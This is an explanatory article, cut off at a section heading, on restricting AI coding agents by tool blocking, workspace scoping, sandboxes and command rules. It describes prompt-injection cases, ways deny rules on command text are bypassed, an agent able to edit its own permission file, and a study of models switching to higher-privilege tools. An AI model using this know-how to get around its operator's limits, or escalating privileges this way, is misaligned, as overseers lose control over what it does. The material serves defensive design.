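# Restricting AI agents by workspace and by tool: what each protects against

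## How an agent acts, and where it can be restricted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for its user to act on, an agent opens files, runs programs, fetches web pages and changes records in online services, using each result to choose its next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run.

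Operators, the people who set an agent up, have two main ways to narrow that reach. Tool-level blocking takes tools away from the agent or refuses some calls to them. Workspace scoping leaves the tools in place but confines their effects to a workspace, a bounded set of directories and, if the operator configures them, network destinations. The two methods protect against different things. If an operator blocks only the file editor, the agent may still be able to overwrite a file with a shell command. Workspace scoping doesn't protect files inside the workspace.

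### The path of a tool call

The harness is the program around the model that offers it tools, checks its calls and runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex. It assembles a prompt from its instructions, the user's request and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text. A call might contain the tool name "shell" and, as its argument, a command that prints a README file. The text does nothing until the harness reads it and runs the operation. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

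The next step depends on the tool. To read a file, a harness can send the operating system a request to open it. To run a shell command, it starts a new process, which may start others, and each of these makes its own requests to the operating system. The operating system grants or refuses requests according to the account under which the process runs, normally the user's own.

A connector is a tool that acts on an outside service with a stored credential. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. In the version described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client inside the harness fetches a list of tools from a server, the model selects one, and the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. The server, which may run on the user's machine or elsewhere, then acts on the outside service. The user's operating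 system carries some of the traffic, but it doesn't control whether someone may close an issue or delete a customer record on that service.

A check can sit at several points along this path:

- Before the model replies, the harness can leave a tool out of the list.
- After the model replies, the harness can compare the call with a set of rules, or pause for approval, in which a person or a reviewing model decides whether the call may proceed.
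- While the tool runs, the operating system can refuse individual requests. A sandbox is an environment that uses this power, or a container or virtual machine, to limit a process and all its children.
- At the far end of a connector, the server and the service behind it can refuse the request.

The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs and apply access controls. It also lets the list of tools vary with the credential, so a credential with narrow rights can yield a shorter list. It is less strict with clients, which "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

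This list of checks omits instructions to the model because they do not stop anything. Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt, including which folders Codex may write to and when to ask for permission, but the sandbox enforces the limits. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to supply their own guardrails.

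### Five tools and a project directory

For example, an agent might work in a project directory on a developer's laptop. The directory holds source code, some uncommitted work (changes not yet recorded in version control), a build script that compiles the project and downloads third-party packages, and a token for accessing the project's database. The developer also keeps a private key elsewhere on the laptop for logging in to other servers. The harness runs under the developer's account, without any restrictions yet.

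| Tool | Actions it offers | Objects it can reach | What carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | read | any file the account can read | the harness |
| Edit file | create, change | any file the account can write | the harness |
| Shell | read, change, delete, run, send | any file or network address open to the account | a new process and its children |
| Web fetch | send a request, read the reply | any web address | the harness |
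| Issue-tracker connector | read, create, change, close | every record the stored credential opens | the connector's server and the tracker |

An effect is an action on an object, such as reading the private key, overwriting the build script or closing an issue. Both parts of this definition have precedents in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which used "permission" for a form of access, such as reading or writing, and "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. Each effect is a pair (*a*, *o*), with *a* from the set *A* of all actions and *o* from the set *O* of all objects. The agent's reachable effects, *R*, are all the pairs it can bring about with the tools it has left, used alone or in combination.

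Tool-level blocking restricts the agent's actions. Removing a tool often shrinks *R* less than the operator expects, because the shell's row in the table contains nearly everything in the rows for reading, editing and fetching. Tools can also be combined. For example, the agent can change the build script with the editor and run it with the shell, which lets it do things it could not do with the editor alone. A tool block therefore protects an object only if no remaining tool, or combination of tools, can reach it.

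Workspace scoping restricts which objects the agent can act on. If *W* is the set of objects in the workspace, the operator wants *R* to lie within *A* × *W*, so that the agent can take any action, but only on objects in *W*. If *W* is the project directory, *R* no longer includes reading the private key, but it still includes deleting the uncommitted work and reading the database token.

### What is restricted, and who enforces it

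A limit can apply to actions or to objects, and either the harness or the operating system can enforce it. All four combinations exist. The examples below come from *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on Claude Code and Codex.

| | The harness enforces it | The operating system enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | a deny rule in Claude Code refuses shell calls that begin with a given command | Codex's read-only mode keeps shell processes from writing |
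| Limit on objects | a path rule in Claude Code refuses the read tool on a folder of keys | Codex's workspace-write mode lets shell processes write only in listed directories |

A workspace limit can be enforced by an operating-system sandbox or only by path checks in the harness's own code. Path checks restrict only the tools whose code runs them. People tend to confuse what is restricted with where the restriction is enforced, because tool blocks usually live in the harness while the best-known workspace limits are sandboxes. They may then credit the workspace with protection that comes from the sandbox.

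The harness is an ordinary program, so if it does not offer a tool and refuses to run calls to it, nothing the model writes will make that tool run. However, as UT Austin notes, rules at this layer govern tool calls and not the processes that those calls start. Once the shell tool has launched the build script, the harness has no further call to inspect.

An operating-system sandbox covers the script and everything the script starts, but it handles only low-level requests, such as those to open a file or connect to an address. These requests don't show whether the developer wanted the agent to post a particular comment on an issue. Checks that depend on what an action means have to happen at a higher level, in the harness or at the service.

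A restriction can fail if the program enforcing it has a flaw. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents of the OpenClaw type, which are general assistants that users run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. In all four, the control on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An operating system puts its checks in the kernel, which runs at a higher privilege level than the programs it governs, so a fault in one of those programs does not by itself remove the check.

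### Sources of harm

The simplest source of harm is the agent's own mistake. If a developer asks it to tidy a project, the agent may interpret the request too broadly and delete uncommitted work. No attacker is involved, and the agent uses only the access the developer gave it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so a long record of sensible behaviour is evidence about the next run but not a guarantee.

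Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it towards someone else's aims. In the five-tool setting, it could arrive in a web page, an issue filed by a stranger or a project file. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI travel agent whose flight-search tool is controlled by an attacker. The search results include a note asking for a $500 payment, and an undefended agent may pay it.

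The problem is hard to fix cleanly because agents need to take up new instructions as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and reasonably summarises both. A tool's documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, as it should. These cases differ from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have little reliable information about an instruction's source. Pirch and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system must stay secure when one of its users falls for a phishing message.

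A malicious dependency can cause damage even if the model does nothing wrong. For example, the agent may run a build script at the developer's request, and a package that the script downloads may contain hostile code. That code runs with the developer's rights as a child of the shell process. A mistake or an injection usually has to pass through the harness as a tool call before it does damage, but here the only call is the legitimate one that started the build. Add-ons for the agent carry a similar risk because they can include their own programs. Pirch and colleagues cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious add-ons in February 2026.

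Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Security engineers now call the properties that these violate confidentiality, integrity and availability. The database token and the private key must stay confidential. The main concern for the source code and the build script is integrity, and for the uncommitted work it is availability, since no other copy exists.

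Effects on outside services belong in a separate category. An unwanted change to an issue in a tracker can be classed as a loss of integrity, but colleagues may also act on it before anyone notices. Recovery also differs. Claude Code saves a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore that version, but Anthropic states that no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote databases, APIs and deployments.

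Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. An agent is in that position because it runs under the developer's account, and without a sandbox the operating system grants its requests as it would the developer's.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and guarantees

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper bear directly on agents. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it chiefly as a way to limit the damage from accident or error, and that reasoning applies well to agents.

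Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because its job changes from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on one issue. It needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but needs nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. An operator who fixes a tool list or a workspace in advance has to cover every task the agent might get, and so grants more privileges than any single task requires.

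Complete mediation means that every access passes through the check meant to govern it. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they urge caution about remembering the result of an earlier check to save time. Zhang and colleagues restate the principle for agents, saying that the check must cover every attempt, not only the first. For example, an agent can reach the private key through the read tool, the shell or any program that the shell starts, so a check on the read tool covers only one of these routes.

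So where an action is checked matters as much as what the check covers. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this problem for browser agents that act through clicks and keystrokes, for which a rule about clicks would make no sense. The ceLLMate system applies its rules to the browser's web requests, because every combination of clicks that changes something on a site ends in such a request. File access can be checked at a similar single point. Pirch and colleagues note that on Unix-like systems, almost any attempt to read stored data goes through one system call, whichever program makes the attempt.

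A guarantee here is a limit that holds whatever the model outputs. No sequence of tool calls, and no program those calls start, can cause any of a given set of harmful effects. Training a model to refuse does not meet this standard. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model-based check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker can work on the remaining 1%. Requiring approval can prevent a good deal of harm, but it does not meet the standard either, because a reviewing model also has an error rate and a person who faces many prompts may start to accept them unread.

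Saltzer and Schroeder made a related distinction between protection and mistake prevention. A feature that makes accidents rare may leave a deliberate breach possible, and they thought it wrong to claim any security for a system that had only such features. Mistake prevention may still be worth having for an operator worried only about the agent's mistakes, but it offers much less against injected instructions or hostile code.

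Even a limit that the operating system enforces is guaranteed only while the agent cannot change it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user could ever access a file, one must also ask whether that user can change the rule about who may access it, and then who can change that rule. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could modify the configuration file that listed its permitted commands. In the five-tool setting, the files that define a tool block or a workspace must be stored where neither the edit tool nor the shell can write.

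## Blocking whole tools

An operator can block a tool by hiding it from the model, refusing the model's calls to it, or leaving it off an allow list. Any of these methods can stop a tool from running if the tool exists when the operator writes the configuration. The methods differ in what the model sees and in how they treat tools added later.

### Hiding, refusing and allowing

The harness hides a tool by leaving its definition out of the list it sends to the model. In Claude Code, a deny rule containing only a tool's name does this, and Anthropic states that the model then never sees the tool. The harness also has to reject calls to the hidden tool, because a model may still write one if the definition appeared earlier in the conversation. If an operator adds such a rule mid-session, Claude Code blocks the tool from the next call.

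To refuse calls, the harness keeps the tool's definition in the list and rejects the call when the model makes it. Operators need this when they want to block only part of a tool, such as certain shell commands. They can also refuse all calls that would otherwise pause for approval. According to Anthropic, such calls fail in the "don't ask" mode of the Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude Code. A refused call uses up a turn and shows the model that the tool exists, so the model may look for another way to do the same thing.

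With an allow list, the harness offers only the tools on the list. Claude Code can start subagents, which are agents that take over part of a task. Anthropic lets operators specify either the tools a subagent gets or the tools it doesn't inherit from its parent.

Despite its name, the Agent SDK's `allowed_tools` setting only lists tools that may run without approval, and all other tools stay available. If an operator lists only the read tool and switches off approval prompts, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files. Combining the list with "don't ask" mode comes closer to a true allow list, but calls that never need approval still run, including read-only shell commands, file reads inside the working directory and calls that start subagents. To remove a built-in tool from such an agent, the operator has to deny it by name.

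Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. Deny rules also apply in the mode that skips approval prompts. However, Anthropic describes one exception. If neither managed settings nor an organisation's login governs the session, a user-installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

The set of tools can also grow during a session. Harnesses with many connectors often load only a short list of tool definitions at the start and let the model search for the rest. Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub, starts with its built-in tools, including the shell, and the model finds most connector tools by searching. According to Anthropic, the Agent SDK also loads its core built-in tools every time and can defer the others.

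Under a deny list, a new tool is available unless a rule matches its name. Wildcards make a match more likely, since one Claude Code rule can block every tool from a given MCP server, or every MCP tool from any server. Under an allow list, a new tool can't be used until the operator adds it. Wildcards weaken this protection, because a rule that allows every tool whose name starts with "get" will allow a new tool with such a name, whatever it does. In "don't ask" mode, the model can see the new tool, but calls to it fail if they need approval.

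Matching by name can also fail because two tools can do the same work under different names. In Cowork, a mode of Anthropic's desktop app, the agent runs shell commands through a connector tool instead of the built-in shell. Anthropic therefore makes any rule that denies the whole built-in shell deny that connector tool too. An operator can't assume that such a rule will also block a third-party connector that runs commands.

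Deny lists also go out of date. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes a trading program whose tests searched the source code for forbidden function names to make sure that its AI component could not place orders. One forbidden name, `place_order`, appeared nowhere in the code, and no list included the functions that did place and sell orders.

### The condition for a guarantee

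Let *T* be the set of all tools available to the agent and *B* the set that the operator blocks. Let *R*(*S*) be the agent's reachable effects when it has only the tools in a set *S*. Blocking *B* secures an effect *e* only if

*e* ∉ *R*(*T* − *B*).

Blocking tools prevents an effect only if no combination of the remaining tools can produce it, so how dangerous the blocked tools look is irrelevant.

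Adding a tool can enlarge *R* but never shrink it, so a guarantee that holds today can lapse when someone connects a new service. With an allow list *L*, the reachable effects stay within *R*(*L*) until someone edits the list or changes what a listed tool does. To guarantee the same with a deny list, the operator would have to make a claim about tools that may not exist yet.

Combinations of tools make the condition harder to meet than it looks. If an operator removes the shell but adds a tool that runs the project's tests, the edit tool can only change files and the test tool can only run the code in the test files. Together, they let the agent run code it has written itself, which is most of what the shell offered. A tool that starts another agent also brings in all the effects of that agent's tools. Takashita points out that if the second agent has the same tools as the first, removing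 the tool that starts it does not change which effects are reachable.

To check the condition, an operator has to work out what the tools could do. Takashita built a checker that does this for the trading program. It traces which functions call which others and reports any path from an entry point, such as the chat window, to a function that the entry point has no permission to use. Takashita then planted eight holes in a copy of the program. The path checker caught all eight, while the search for forbidden names caught two.

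This is modest evidence, since the same person wrote the program, the checker and the holes. When Takashita applied the checker to a second program, it first reported only three of the 11 entry points with access to dangerous functions, because of two gaps in the analysis. An operator who lists the effects of an agent's tools can overlook some in the same way.

### Applying the condition to the five tools

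In the earlier project directory example, suppose the operator denies the edit and fetch tools to stop the agent from changing files or sending data to the web, but leaves the read tool, the shell and the issue-tracker connector. The agent can still cause all the same effects, because a shell command can overwrite the build script, delete the uncommitted work or contact any web address that the account can reach. Anthropic likewise warns that blocking or limiting Claude Code's fetch tool doesn't prevent network access as long as the agent has the shell.

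Blocking the edit tool may still prevent some accidents, because the agent can no longer damage a file by using that tool carelessly. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms this is mistake prevention, and it does not protect against an injected instruction to use the shell.

Now the operator denies the shell too, which leaves the read tool and the connector. The agent can no longer change or delete any file on the laptop, or send requests to arbitrary web addresses. It also can't run the build script, so it can't start hostile code in a downloaded package. These protections hold as long as the two remaining tools do only what the operator thinks they do.

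The private key is still at risk. The read tool can open any file that the account can read, and the connector can write text into an issue. Neither tool could expose the key alone, but an injected instruction could lead the agent to use both and copy the key into a comment that outsiders can see. The database token could leak the same way. The agent can't use the token itself, because it has no tool left that connects to the database, but someone who reads the comment might be able to use it.

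An operator who relies only on blocking tools also has to remove either the read tool or the connector to keep these secrets confidential. Removing the connector also protects the issues, and the agent can still read the project and answer questions about it. That may be enough for a code review, but the agent cannot fix a bug.

### An inventory of one agent's tools

Takashita applied a similar test to the tools of a commercial coding agent that had helped prepare the paper. At Takashita's request, the agent listed every tool its harness offered in one session, noted whether each was visible at the start or only after a search, and sorted the tools by their effects into ten broad classes. The session had 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start.

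For each class, Takashita then worked out what would happen if an operator removed every tool with that effect except the shell.

| Class of effect | Tools visible at the start | Tools found by search | Still reachable through the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | yes |
| Change the repository | 1 | 7 | yes |
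| Read secrets in the environment | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Change an external service | 12 | 28 | no |
| Publish to a public place | 1 | 9 | no |
| Reach a person | 7 | 4 | no |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | no |
| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | no |

Five of the ten classes stayed reachable. The other five became unreachable only because the shell lacked the credentials they required, such as an identity for sending messages or publishing.

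The table shows that removing only the shell closed one class, reading secrets in the environment, because every other class had at least one more tool. For starting a process, reaching the network and changing the repository, the shell was the only tool visible at the start, but the agent could find others by search. An operator should therefore not judge from the opening list alone which classes removing a tool will close.

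Closing the network class would mean removing the shell and six other tools, and even that may not block all network access. Takashita counted the effects that each tool declares and did not examine combinations of tools. A tool that starts processes might start one that uses the network.

The figures come from one session and one author, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. Takashita calls the result "a reading, not an audit", and nobody tried to produce the effects. The harness also checked individual calls through a permission mode that the inventory could not account for, so some calls counted as reachable might have needed approval. A session with other connectors would give a different split from five and five. The reason for the split probably applies more widely, since a shell can do most of what other local tools do but cannot act on a service that rejects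 it.

### Effects that need a credential

Blocking a tool is most effective when an action requires a credential that only that tool holds. If a connector holds the only credential the agent can use for an outside service, removing the connector prevents the agent from making changes there, even if it keeps its shell. The agent may still be able to send the service a request from the shell, but the service will reject any change sent without the credential.

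In the five-tool setting, if the issue tracker's credential is stored on a remote MCP server that the developer's account cannot read, denying the connector prevents the agent from changing, creating or closing issues. But the database token is in the project directory, so denying a database connector would do little while the agent had a shell that could read the token and connect to the database. An operator therefore has to check where else the credential, or another with the same rights, might be found, such as in a file, an environment variable or a command-line program the developer has already logged in to. In Takashita's session, the shell could read secrets in the environment.

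An operator can also keep part of a connector, for example by allowing the tools that read issues and denying those that change them. This protects the issues only if the allowed tools do no more than their descriptions state. They may do more, and Takashita cites an audit of tool servers that looked for undeclared capabilities. Giving the connector a read-only credential is safer, because the service will then refuse any change, whichever tool requests it.

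### Tool lists by role

Organisations that run several agents can write an allow list for each role. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes a system called Rel(AI)Build that assigns every agent to one of five tiers:

- Read-only agents explore and review code with tools for reading and searching files.
- Scribe agents can also write files, but only in declared directories.
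- Operations agents, which handle tasks such as deployment, have a shell.
- Specialist agents write and analyse code, and have a shell.
- Orchestrator agents coordinate the others and have no restrictions on their tools.

Under the reachability condition, the step from scribe to operations matters most because it adds the shell. From operations upward, an agent's choice of file tools makes little difference, since the shell can do the same things. Differences in connectors can still matter because of their credentials.

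Rel(AI)Build checks each agent's definition when someone installs it, and the installation fails if the definition lists a tool outside the agent's tier. Once the agent is running, enforcement depends on the harness. Madatha reports that Claude Code reads the definition's tool list at the start of a session and rejects calls to other tools, whereas Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce the list. With those harnesses, a tier on its own only records which tools the agent should use. Madatha tested whether the checks catch deliberate violations, but has not yet studied how the system affects developers' work.

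Few projects seem to declare such limits. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared permissions. This figure is rough because it rests on only 31 confirmed cases and a parser that Madatha calls fragile.

### Removal compared with instruction

Rel(AI)Build also relies on instructions for some limits. Its git agent has a shell, and its prompt includes a rule against changing git's configuration. A filter on command text backs up this rule, but the prompt alone can't enforce it.

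Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often models choose a more powerful tool than they need. They built 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any one of the six could complete it. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked the first time.

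The agent had up to five turns. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all three lower-privilege ones. In one case, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a course. When the ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, the agent switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open-weight models, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failed calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool straight away in five cases, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

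The standard is strict. A person who has seen two narrow tools fail might also switch to a more powerful one, but the study counts this as a violation because a third narrow tool was still untried. The simulation also favours escalation, since only the narrow tools ever fail. Even so, temporary errors are common in real systems, and the agent could have succeeded by trying the same tool again.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. The researchers tested one such method, AgentAlign, on two models. On a separate benchmark of harmful tasks, it cut the first model's score from 67.4% to 10.5% and the second's from 41.9% to 6.7%. The rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for the first model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the second. This makes sense because the training targeted harmful requests, and the requests in the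 privilege study were harmless.

The researchers also told three Qwen models to prefer tools with minimal privileges and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This lowered the rate, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools started to fail. Training the models on privilege worked better. The rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and to 18.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed little.

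Even the best of these trained models made an over-privileged choice in almost one case in five. Removing the three higher-privilege tools from each task would have reduced that rate to zero, and the other three tools were enough to complete every task. Removal also remains effective under prompt injection, because injected text cannot make the harness run a removed tool.

Real operators have a harder choice because they often don't know in advance which tools a task will need. Instructions and training can reduce unnecessary use of the powerful tools that have to stay available.

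### The cost in completed tasks

Removing tools might make an agent less useful. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools on Claude Code and Codex: the agent's default set, a set that kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching files but removed the editing tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code.

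Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 repairs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and ran every task three times with each set. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points across the three sets, and none of the main comparisons was statistically significant.

Costs varied more. The researchers compared the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets:

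| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost with the single code tool | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | yes |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | no |
| Repairs | Claude Code | +14.4% | no |
| Repairs | Codex | −19.9% | yes |

Claude Code's cost probably rose for two reasons. Without an edit tool, the agent had to write each change as a script, and its output grew by 39.9%. Failed attempts also ran longer, and the cost gap shrank to 4.1% on the tasks that the agent solved with all three tool sets. The set that removed only the editing tools most closely matches what an operator would do to deny editing but keep the shell. On repairs with Codex, this set cost 4.8% more than the default, a small but significant difference.

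The agent could run code with every tool set in this experiment, which is the most important fact for security. The shell or the code tool could also do the work of the removed tools, so it isn't surprising that the pass rates barely changed. An operator can deny the edit tool and lose few completed tasks, but the denial also protects little, because the agent can make the same edits by running code.

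The result may also depend on how strong the model is. The researchers note that SWE-agent, an earlier coding agent, scored 10.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench with specialised tools than with a plain shell in its developers' 2024 tests. More recent agents have done well with a shell alone.

Codex had no setting to switch off its editing tool, so its restrictions were only instructions. Codex mostly complied. In the logs the researchers checked, it used the tool seven times with one restricted set and four times with the other, compared with 344 times with the default set. This doesn't contradict the results on over-privileged choices, because here the permitted tools worked normally and nothing pushed the agent towards the forbidden one. It also doesn't show how well Codex would follow the instruction if an injected instruction conflicted with it.

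Removing code execution altogether prevents most effects on local files, but the experiment doesn't show how much this limits the agent's work. An agent without code execution can still read a bug report and edit the source, but it can't run the tests to check its fix.

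## Rules on commands and arguments

An operator can restrict the shell with argument rules instead of removing it. An argument rule allows or blocks a tool call based on what the model put in it, such as the text of a command, the path of a file or the domain of a web address.

### How Claude Code's rules work

A rule in Claude Code is a tool's name, with an optional specifier in parentheses. `Bash` covers every shell command, and `Bash(git log *)` covers commands that begin with `git log`. The asterisk stands for any text, and a specifier without one matches only that exact command. Anthropic advises operators to put the asterisk after the subcommand, because the words before the asterisk limit what the rule covers. `Bash(git *)` covers every git command, including those that publish work to a server.

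Rules for reading and editing take path patterns, and rules for the fetch tool take a domain. Deny and ask rules can also match one named argument of a built-in tool, such as the model a subagent should use. Allow rules can't, because a call with one acceptable value may still be unsafe. A rule on a named argument doesn't apply to calls that omit the argument.

Every rule is a deny, ask or allow rule. Let *D*, *Q* and *P* be the sets of calls that match at least one deny, ask or allow rule respectively. For a call *c*, Claude Code

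- refuses *c* if *c* ∈ *D*;
- pauses for approval if *c* ∈ *Q* − *D*;
- runs *c* without approval if *c* ∈ *P* − (*D* ∪ *Q*);
- otherwise leaves the decision to the session's permission mode.

A narrow rule does not override a broad one, so an ask rule on all git commands still pauses the agent when a more specific allow rule also matches.

One of Anthropic's examples allows commands that begin with `npm run` or `git commit` and denies those that begin with `git push`. With these rules, an agent's calls have the following results:

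| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit changes | Claude Code runs it |
| Push to a server | Claude Code refuses it |
| Commit and push, joined in one command line | Claude Code refuses it, because one part matches a deny rule |
| Run a project script through `npm run` | Claude Code runs it, whatever the script contains |
| Delete a file | the permission mode decides |

Claude Code splits joined commands and checks each part against the rules. It blocks the whole line if any part is denied, and runs the line without approval only if every part is allowed. For symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, a deny rule applies if either the link or its target matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do.

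### When no rule matches

The permission mode can turn the same rules into a strict allow list or a loose deny list. The main modes treat unmatched calls as follows:

| Mode | Calls that no rule matches |
|---|---|
| Manual | pause for the user before most edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | run if they edit files in the workspace; most others pause |
| Auto | go to a second model, which reviews them |
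| Don't ask | fail if they would need approval |
| Bypass permissions | run, with few exceptions |

Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only shell commands that normally run without approval in every mode. Operators can't edit this list, but they can write deny or ask rules for the commands on it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the default mode on several plans, and an October update scheduled the rollout for the following week. If an operator relies on the default, a model may now review commands that used to wait for a person, even though the operator's rules haven't changed. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its own tests.

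### Rules from several files

Claude Code combines rules from the user's own settings, the project's shared settings, the user's private settings for that project, the command line and any settings an organisation manages. A deny rule from any of these sources overrides an allow rule from any other. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* therefore recommends centrally managed deny rules for paths the agent should never touch, since users can't override them with their own allow rules.

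Claude Code also combines allow rules from different settings files, so a new one in any file can widen what the agent may do. An organisation can prevent this by making its managed settings the only source of rules. A downloaded project may contain its own allow rules, so Claude Code applies them only after the user accepts the folder as trusted. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

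Some rules look protective but match nothing. For example, Claude Code accepts a rule that denies the write tool on a folder, but checks file changes only against edit rules. A path that begins with a single slash can also mislead, because its starting point depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a user's personal settings, a deny rule for `/secrets/**` protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, not the project's secrets folder. Startup warnings catch some of these mistakes, and trying a harmless call that the rule should refuse would catch others.

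### A request and the process it starts

A rule judges a request before the tool runs, so it doesn't cover the processes that a permitted command starts. UT Austin's lecture slides compare what three common rules stop with what they cannot stop:

| Rule | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the read tool on a folder of keys | reading the keys with that tool | a shell process reading the same keys |
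| Deny commands that begin with a given deletion command | commands that begin that way | a script that deletes files |
| Allow a harmless status command | nothing, as it only removes a prompt | not applicable |

UT Austin describes deny patterns on command text as guardrails against accidents. Anthropic's documentation describes somewhat wider coverage for path rules than the slides do. A deny rule on reading a file also applies to common file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell, and to files that a command line names as its input. It doesn't apply to a program that opens the file on its own.

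In the project directory example, the harness checks only the command that runs the build script, so an operator who allows that command also allows whatever the script and its downloaded packages do.

The reachability condition for whole tools therefore also applies to individual calls. If *C* is the set of calls that the rules permit, the rules prevent an effect *e* only if *e* ∉ *R*(*C*). The set *R*(*C*) of reachable effects includes everything that processes started by those calls can do. Without a sandbox, permission to run project code can add to *R*(*C*) almost everything the developer's account can do.

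### Command text and web addresses

Rules on shell commands can also miss a call, because the same program can be started in forms that the rule doesn't match. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and that it "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A rule that allows any use of a launcher, a program whose purpose is to run other programs, also allows whatever it launches. Anthropic therefore advises operators to name both the launcher and the inner command in the rule. For some launchers, and for file searches that delete files or run commands, Claude Code doesn't treat a general allow rule as approval.

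Anthropic describes as fragile any rule meant to constrain a command's arguments. For example, an operator might want to let a download program contact only one site. Harmlessly reordering the command's options can stop the rule from matching, and the site can redirect the program to a different address. Anthropic suggests denying the shell's download programs and allowing the fetch tool only for chosen domains. If the restriction must hold, the operator should also add a network allow list in the sandbox.

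A domain rule is more reliable on the fetch tool because the address is a separate argument, and Claude Code compares only its host name. A rule for one domain doesn't cover its subdomains unless the operator adds them. A wildcard at the end of a domain can't match a dot, so the rule can't match a longer domain that an attacker could register.

Rules on command text can still be useful. On a personal laptop, UT Austin's instructor allows every shell command except about 20 well-known disasters, such as erasing a disk. In the slides, the instructor explains that this is acceptable because they push all important work to a server and review the agent's changes. The instructor advises students to begin with a few read-only commands and add allow rules one at a time, when they can explain why skipping the prompt is safe.

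### What argument rules can express

Argument rules are most useful for separating actions that a workspace boundary treats alike. Committing and pushing both work on the same project directory, so a limit on directories can't allow one and block the other. A network limit could stop the push by blocking the server, but then the agent couldn't fetch updates from it either. Messages to a colleague and to a stranger may also use the same tool and mail server, and differ only in the recipient.

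The protection from a rule on commands or arguments depends on the tool. With a shell, a rule against pushing mainly prevents accidents. But if a connector holds the only credential for sending mail, the agent can send mail only by calling that connector with the recipient in a named argument. A rule on that argument can guarantee that mail goes only to known people, provided the connector sends only to the address in the argument.

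Claude Code's allow rules can't express this limit because they can't test a connector's arguments. The operator would need a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can refuse it. The hook's refusal overrides an allow rule, but its approval doesn't override a deny rule.

### Progent

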